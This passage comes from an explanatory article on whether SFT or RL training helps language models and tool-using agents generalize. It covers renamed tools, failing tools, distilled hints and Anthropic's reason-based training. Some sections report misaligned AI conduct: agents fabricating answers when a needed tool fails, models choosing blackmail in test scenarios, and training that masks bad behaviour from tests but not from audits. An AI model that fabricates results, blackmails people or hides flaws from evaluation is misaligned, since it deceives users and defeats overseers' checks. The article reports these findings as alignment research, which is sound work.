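Varied prompts raised the score with new symbols from 0% to 84%, although the model was still imitating answers without worked reasoning. This is good evidence that imitation doesn't have to limit a model to one set of names. But varied prompts hardly helped when the cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, because training never included numbers that large. Chu and colleagues' card test thus combines a new rule with new arithmetic, and the model needed worked reasoning to do the arithmetic.

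The comparison with RL is less clear. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT models were copying solutions that a reward had helped to produce. In Sokoban, the RL reward was for matching an expert's move, so it wasn't an outcome reward. The comparison also doesn't include an RL run with varied prompts. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these tests, including those with changed rules. The scores may therefore be higher than a developer would get without knowing the change in advance.

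In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the amount of training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT, given one correct solution per problem, did worse, but RL had learned from eight attempts at each problem.

Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data more closely to the RL data. With about 39,000 examples, as many as there were correct solutions in RL, SFT came close to RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match RL's total, made SFT about equal to RL. They suggest that incorrect solutions still contain useful steps. SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

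The amount of data can therefore explain much of RL's apparent advantage. But the best mixture again relied on a model that RL had already trained, so this result doesn't show that the reward is unnecessary. The tests also changed the subject, not the rules of a task. Some of the gaps may come from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 10%, a model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, probably because it gave answers in a form the grader couldn't read.

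Other papers also point to the training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning and that another well-known comparison used fairly short training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL in models that process images.

### Renaming an agent's tools

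Developers often train an agent by recording a stronger model doing a set of tasks, then fine-tuning the agent to imitate the recorded actions. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents had learned what the actions do or only what they are called. They replaced the action names with synonyms in one test and meaningless symbols in another. The descriptions still explained each action, and the actions worked as before.

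The table shows scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

| Agent | Task | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | WebShop | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | WebShop | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-14b, after imitation | WebShop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before imitation | ALFWorld | 46 | 47 | 52 |
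| Qwen3-8B, after imitation | ALFWorld | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

In the clearest comparison, imitation training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10.5 to 14.5 points with new ones. Testing only with the original names would have missed this drop. The effect wasn't always this bad, and trained agents often still did better than untrained ones after the change. Strange names can also be hard for a model without this training, as GPT-5-mini's result with symbols shows.

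RL doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, used RL to train agents to call functions, rewarding correct calls and correct formatting. When the tools were presented in ways the agents hadn't seen in training, accuracy fell by nearly 25%. An agent that reads the tool descriptions and one that recognises familiar names make the same calls in training, so they earn the same rewards.

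Their method adds another test during training. It first replaces informative names with neutral ones, so that `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. It then makes a second version of the tool list with different neutral names, a different order and some inferior copies of the tools, which might, for example, be described as out of date. Because it is known which tools in the two lists are equivalent, the method can penalise the agent for choosing a tool from one list that doesn't match its choice from the other.

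The penalty compares the agent's probabilities for equivalent tools, using

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

where q(a) is the probability of choosing tool *a* from the first list and p(a) is the probability of choosing its equivalent from the second. D is 0 when the probabilities match. The penalty is separate from the reward, so the agent still has to solve the task. This recovered 10.5% of accuracy after new changes, without reducing accuracy on the original tools. When the agent is in use, a small program translates real tool names into neutral ones and back again, so the agent never sees the real names.

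### When tools fail or change what they do

Renaming leaves the old strategy correct, but other changes don't. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use twelve tools to answer questions about places. One tool found a place's coordinates from its name, and another found its phone number from the coordinates. They compared SFT on correct demonstrations with RL that gave 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for formatting.

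The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where the researchers changed several tools separately, the figures are averages.

| Change | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 91 |
| Tools have random codes for names | 65 | 86 |
| A familiar name now belongs to a tool for something else | 50 | 69 |
| A tool returns an error, but another can do its job | 55 | 68 |
| A tool returns an error that names its replacement | 57 | 89 |
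| The discount on a ticket price changes | 73 | 92 |
| One new tool does the work of two | 81 | 90 |
| Tools need information in the reverse order | 40 | 44 |
| Questions and tools are about medical registration instead of places | 59 | 88 |

RL did better throughout, often by a wide margin, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the order of the tools was reversed. For example, an agent trained to get coordinates from a name and then a phone number from the coordinates now had to work in the other direction. The tool descriptions explained this, but both models often followed the old order.

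Neither SFT nor RL prepared the agents for tasks that had become impossible. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the SFT model almost never declined to answer. It typically ignored the error and made up a result, while the RL model often acknowledged the error but still made one up. Every training question had an answer, and the reward gave no credit for saying that a question couldn't be answered. An outcome reward can therefore leave out part of the goal, much as a reward written for grass and dirt doesn't cover lava.

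The SFT demonstrations showed only successful tool calls, while the RL model had encountered errors in its own attempts. To see how much this mattered, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the demonstrations without using the specific variations in the test set. Some demonstrations had different tool names, some showed the agent recovering after a tool failed, and others ended with the agent declining to answer.

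This greatly reduced the failures. When a familiar name belonged to a different tool, the model lost 4% of its original accuracy, down from 50%. It also declined 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. Lv and colleagues report that the loss for the reversed order also fell, from 28% to 10%, but their detailed results imply that the first figure should be about 52%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

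Each kind of training example helped with different problems. Training only on demonstrations of recovery almost eliminated the loss when an error named a replacement tool, but the model still declined only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Demonstrations of declining raised that figure to 99.2% but did little for the other tests. Changing the tool names in the examples helped with misleading names and, less obviously, with the reversed order. Training examples therefore need to vary in the ways the environment is likely to change later, as the theory of learning from several environments also suggests.

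### Entirely new tools and environments

An agent can also learn how to learn new tools. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) presents ToolMaster, a method that first uses SFT to train an agent to imitate a teacher that tries out tools and corrects its own mistakes. RL then trains the agent to combine these trials with doing the task. The paper reports clearly better results than earlier methods on unseen tools. The SFT stage teaches a way of adapting, which can remain useful even when none of the tools in the demonstrations are available.

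*ToolOmni* (2026) reports a 52.2% success rate with unseen tools of familiar kinds and 55.95% with new kinds. An earlier system, ToolLlama-v2, reached about 39% on both. The systems differ in more than their training signals, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of those signals.

When the whole environment changes, RL helps in most cases but can do considerable harm. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained agents in one environment and tested them in others that required different knowledge and actions. Most agents improved in the new environments, but the WebShop score of 7-billion-parameter models fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after they trained on BabyAI, a simple grid world. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer better when their training environments contain more information and require more complex planning.

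Most of these tests change only one thing or a few at once, which makes it hard to tell how changes combine. *AgriManager* (2026), a set of farm-management tests, varies the form of the agent's observations, actions and rewards both separately and together.

### Advice in the prompt and advice in the weights

A person who knows a good strategy can also put it in the model's prompt as a hint. On the five-place map, the hint might tell the agent to go through A. If a wall then blocks the way from A to G, someone can delete the hint, or the agent can ignore it after its move fails.

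Developers can also build a hint into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They let a model solve problems with the hint in its prompt, then train a model to give the same solutions without the hint. This is a form of distillation, and it reduces

D(π(·|x,h) ‖ π_θ(·|x))

where D is the same measure of difference as before, x is the problem, h is the hint, π is the model that sees the hint and π_θ is the model in training. If this reaches 0, the new model behaves as though the hint were always there. That saves space in the prompt and makes the advice hard to forget, but nobody can delete the hint when the wall goes up. They have to retrain the model or give it new instructions that override the habit.

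New instructions work only if the model still acts on them, and training can change whether it does. In Lv and colleagues' test with replacement tools, the error message named the tool to use instead, and the researchers scored how quickly the agent stopped calling the old one, from 0 to 1. The untrained model averaged 0.90, the RL model 0.99 and the SFT model only 0.21. SFT on clean demonstrations had made the model much worse at using new advice, even though it answered more questions correctly overall.

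A model can repeat advice without acting on it. In one of Lv and colleagues' examples, a tool's description said that a discounted ticket now cost 0.1 times the original price. The SFT model wrote that it should divide the discounted price, 18.8, by 0.1, but it gave the result as 94, which is 18.8 divided by 0.2. In training, 0.2 had been the factor for child tickets.

Advice learned in training can still work under new rules if the training examples require the model to read the current rules. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked Sokoban solutions from Qwen3-8B. Llama solved 21% of puzzles with new symbols when the training solutions always used the same names for the directions, and 99% when the names varied. Llama learned Qwen's strategy in both cases, since it solved 99% of puzzles with the usual names, but only the varied examples taught it to use the names in the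 prompt.

An agent can also store what it learns outside its weights, as notes or short programs that it looks up during later tasks. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes SAGE, which gives an agent sequences of similar tasks and uses RL to improve how it acquires skills. Stored skills can go out of date in different ways. A program that calls a tool by name breaks when the tool is renamed. A note to find the coordinates before the phone number still works after the renaming, but becomes wrong if the task requires the opposite order.

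Such notes are easier to inspect, correct and give to another model than habits stored in the weights. But an agent that relies on an outdated note can make the same mistake as one with an outdated habit. None of the experiments described here compares notes with training on the same lesson after the task changes, so they don't show how much storing the lesson outside the weights would help.

### Teaching the reasons for an action

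Advice is easier to reconsider if it comes with reasons, as with the James Webb telescope's deployment plan. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether training a model on reasons also helps it behave well in new situations.

Some of Anthropic's tests give a model a chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. Anthropic reports that some training lowered the rate of bad behaviour in these tests but not in separate automated audits. This could be dangerous, because the tests would no longer reveal a problem that was still there. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. Anthropic got better results by teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, and by training on fuller descriptions of the character it wanted Claude to have.

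Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports on a model that initially chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Training on good responses reduced this to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%. Including the reasoning also gave the model more text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the further drop came from the reasons and how much from the extra text.

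In another set of examples, which was much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. According to Anthropic's account, reposted in *teaching claude why*, training on 3 million tokens of these examples produced the same improvement as training on about 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. This is stronger evidence of transfer, because the model was trained to give advice but the test required it to act. However, the two sets differed in their situations as well as their reasoning, so the new situations could account for some of the benefit.

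In another experiment, Anthropic first gave two models different documents about why they should prefer certain cheeses. One set explained the preferences as valuing affordable products, and the other as supporting America. Anthropic then trained both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each model extended those preferences to new cases according to the value in its own documents.

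As with the expert's route through A, the examples alone couldn't show which value the preferences expressed. The documents supplied that information, but they may also have taught the values directly. Testing a model trained on the documents but not on the cheese examples would show how much the examples contributed.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that in small models too, training on the reason for a behaviour could help the behaviour generalise better than training on examples alone. It also found that later harmless fine-tuning can erase a learned behaviour. The behaviour lasted better if the model had been trained on explanatory documents before fine-tuning, or if its training included ordinary text it had generated itself.
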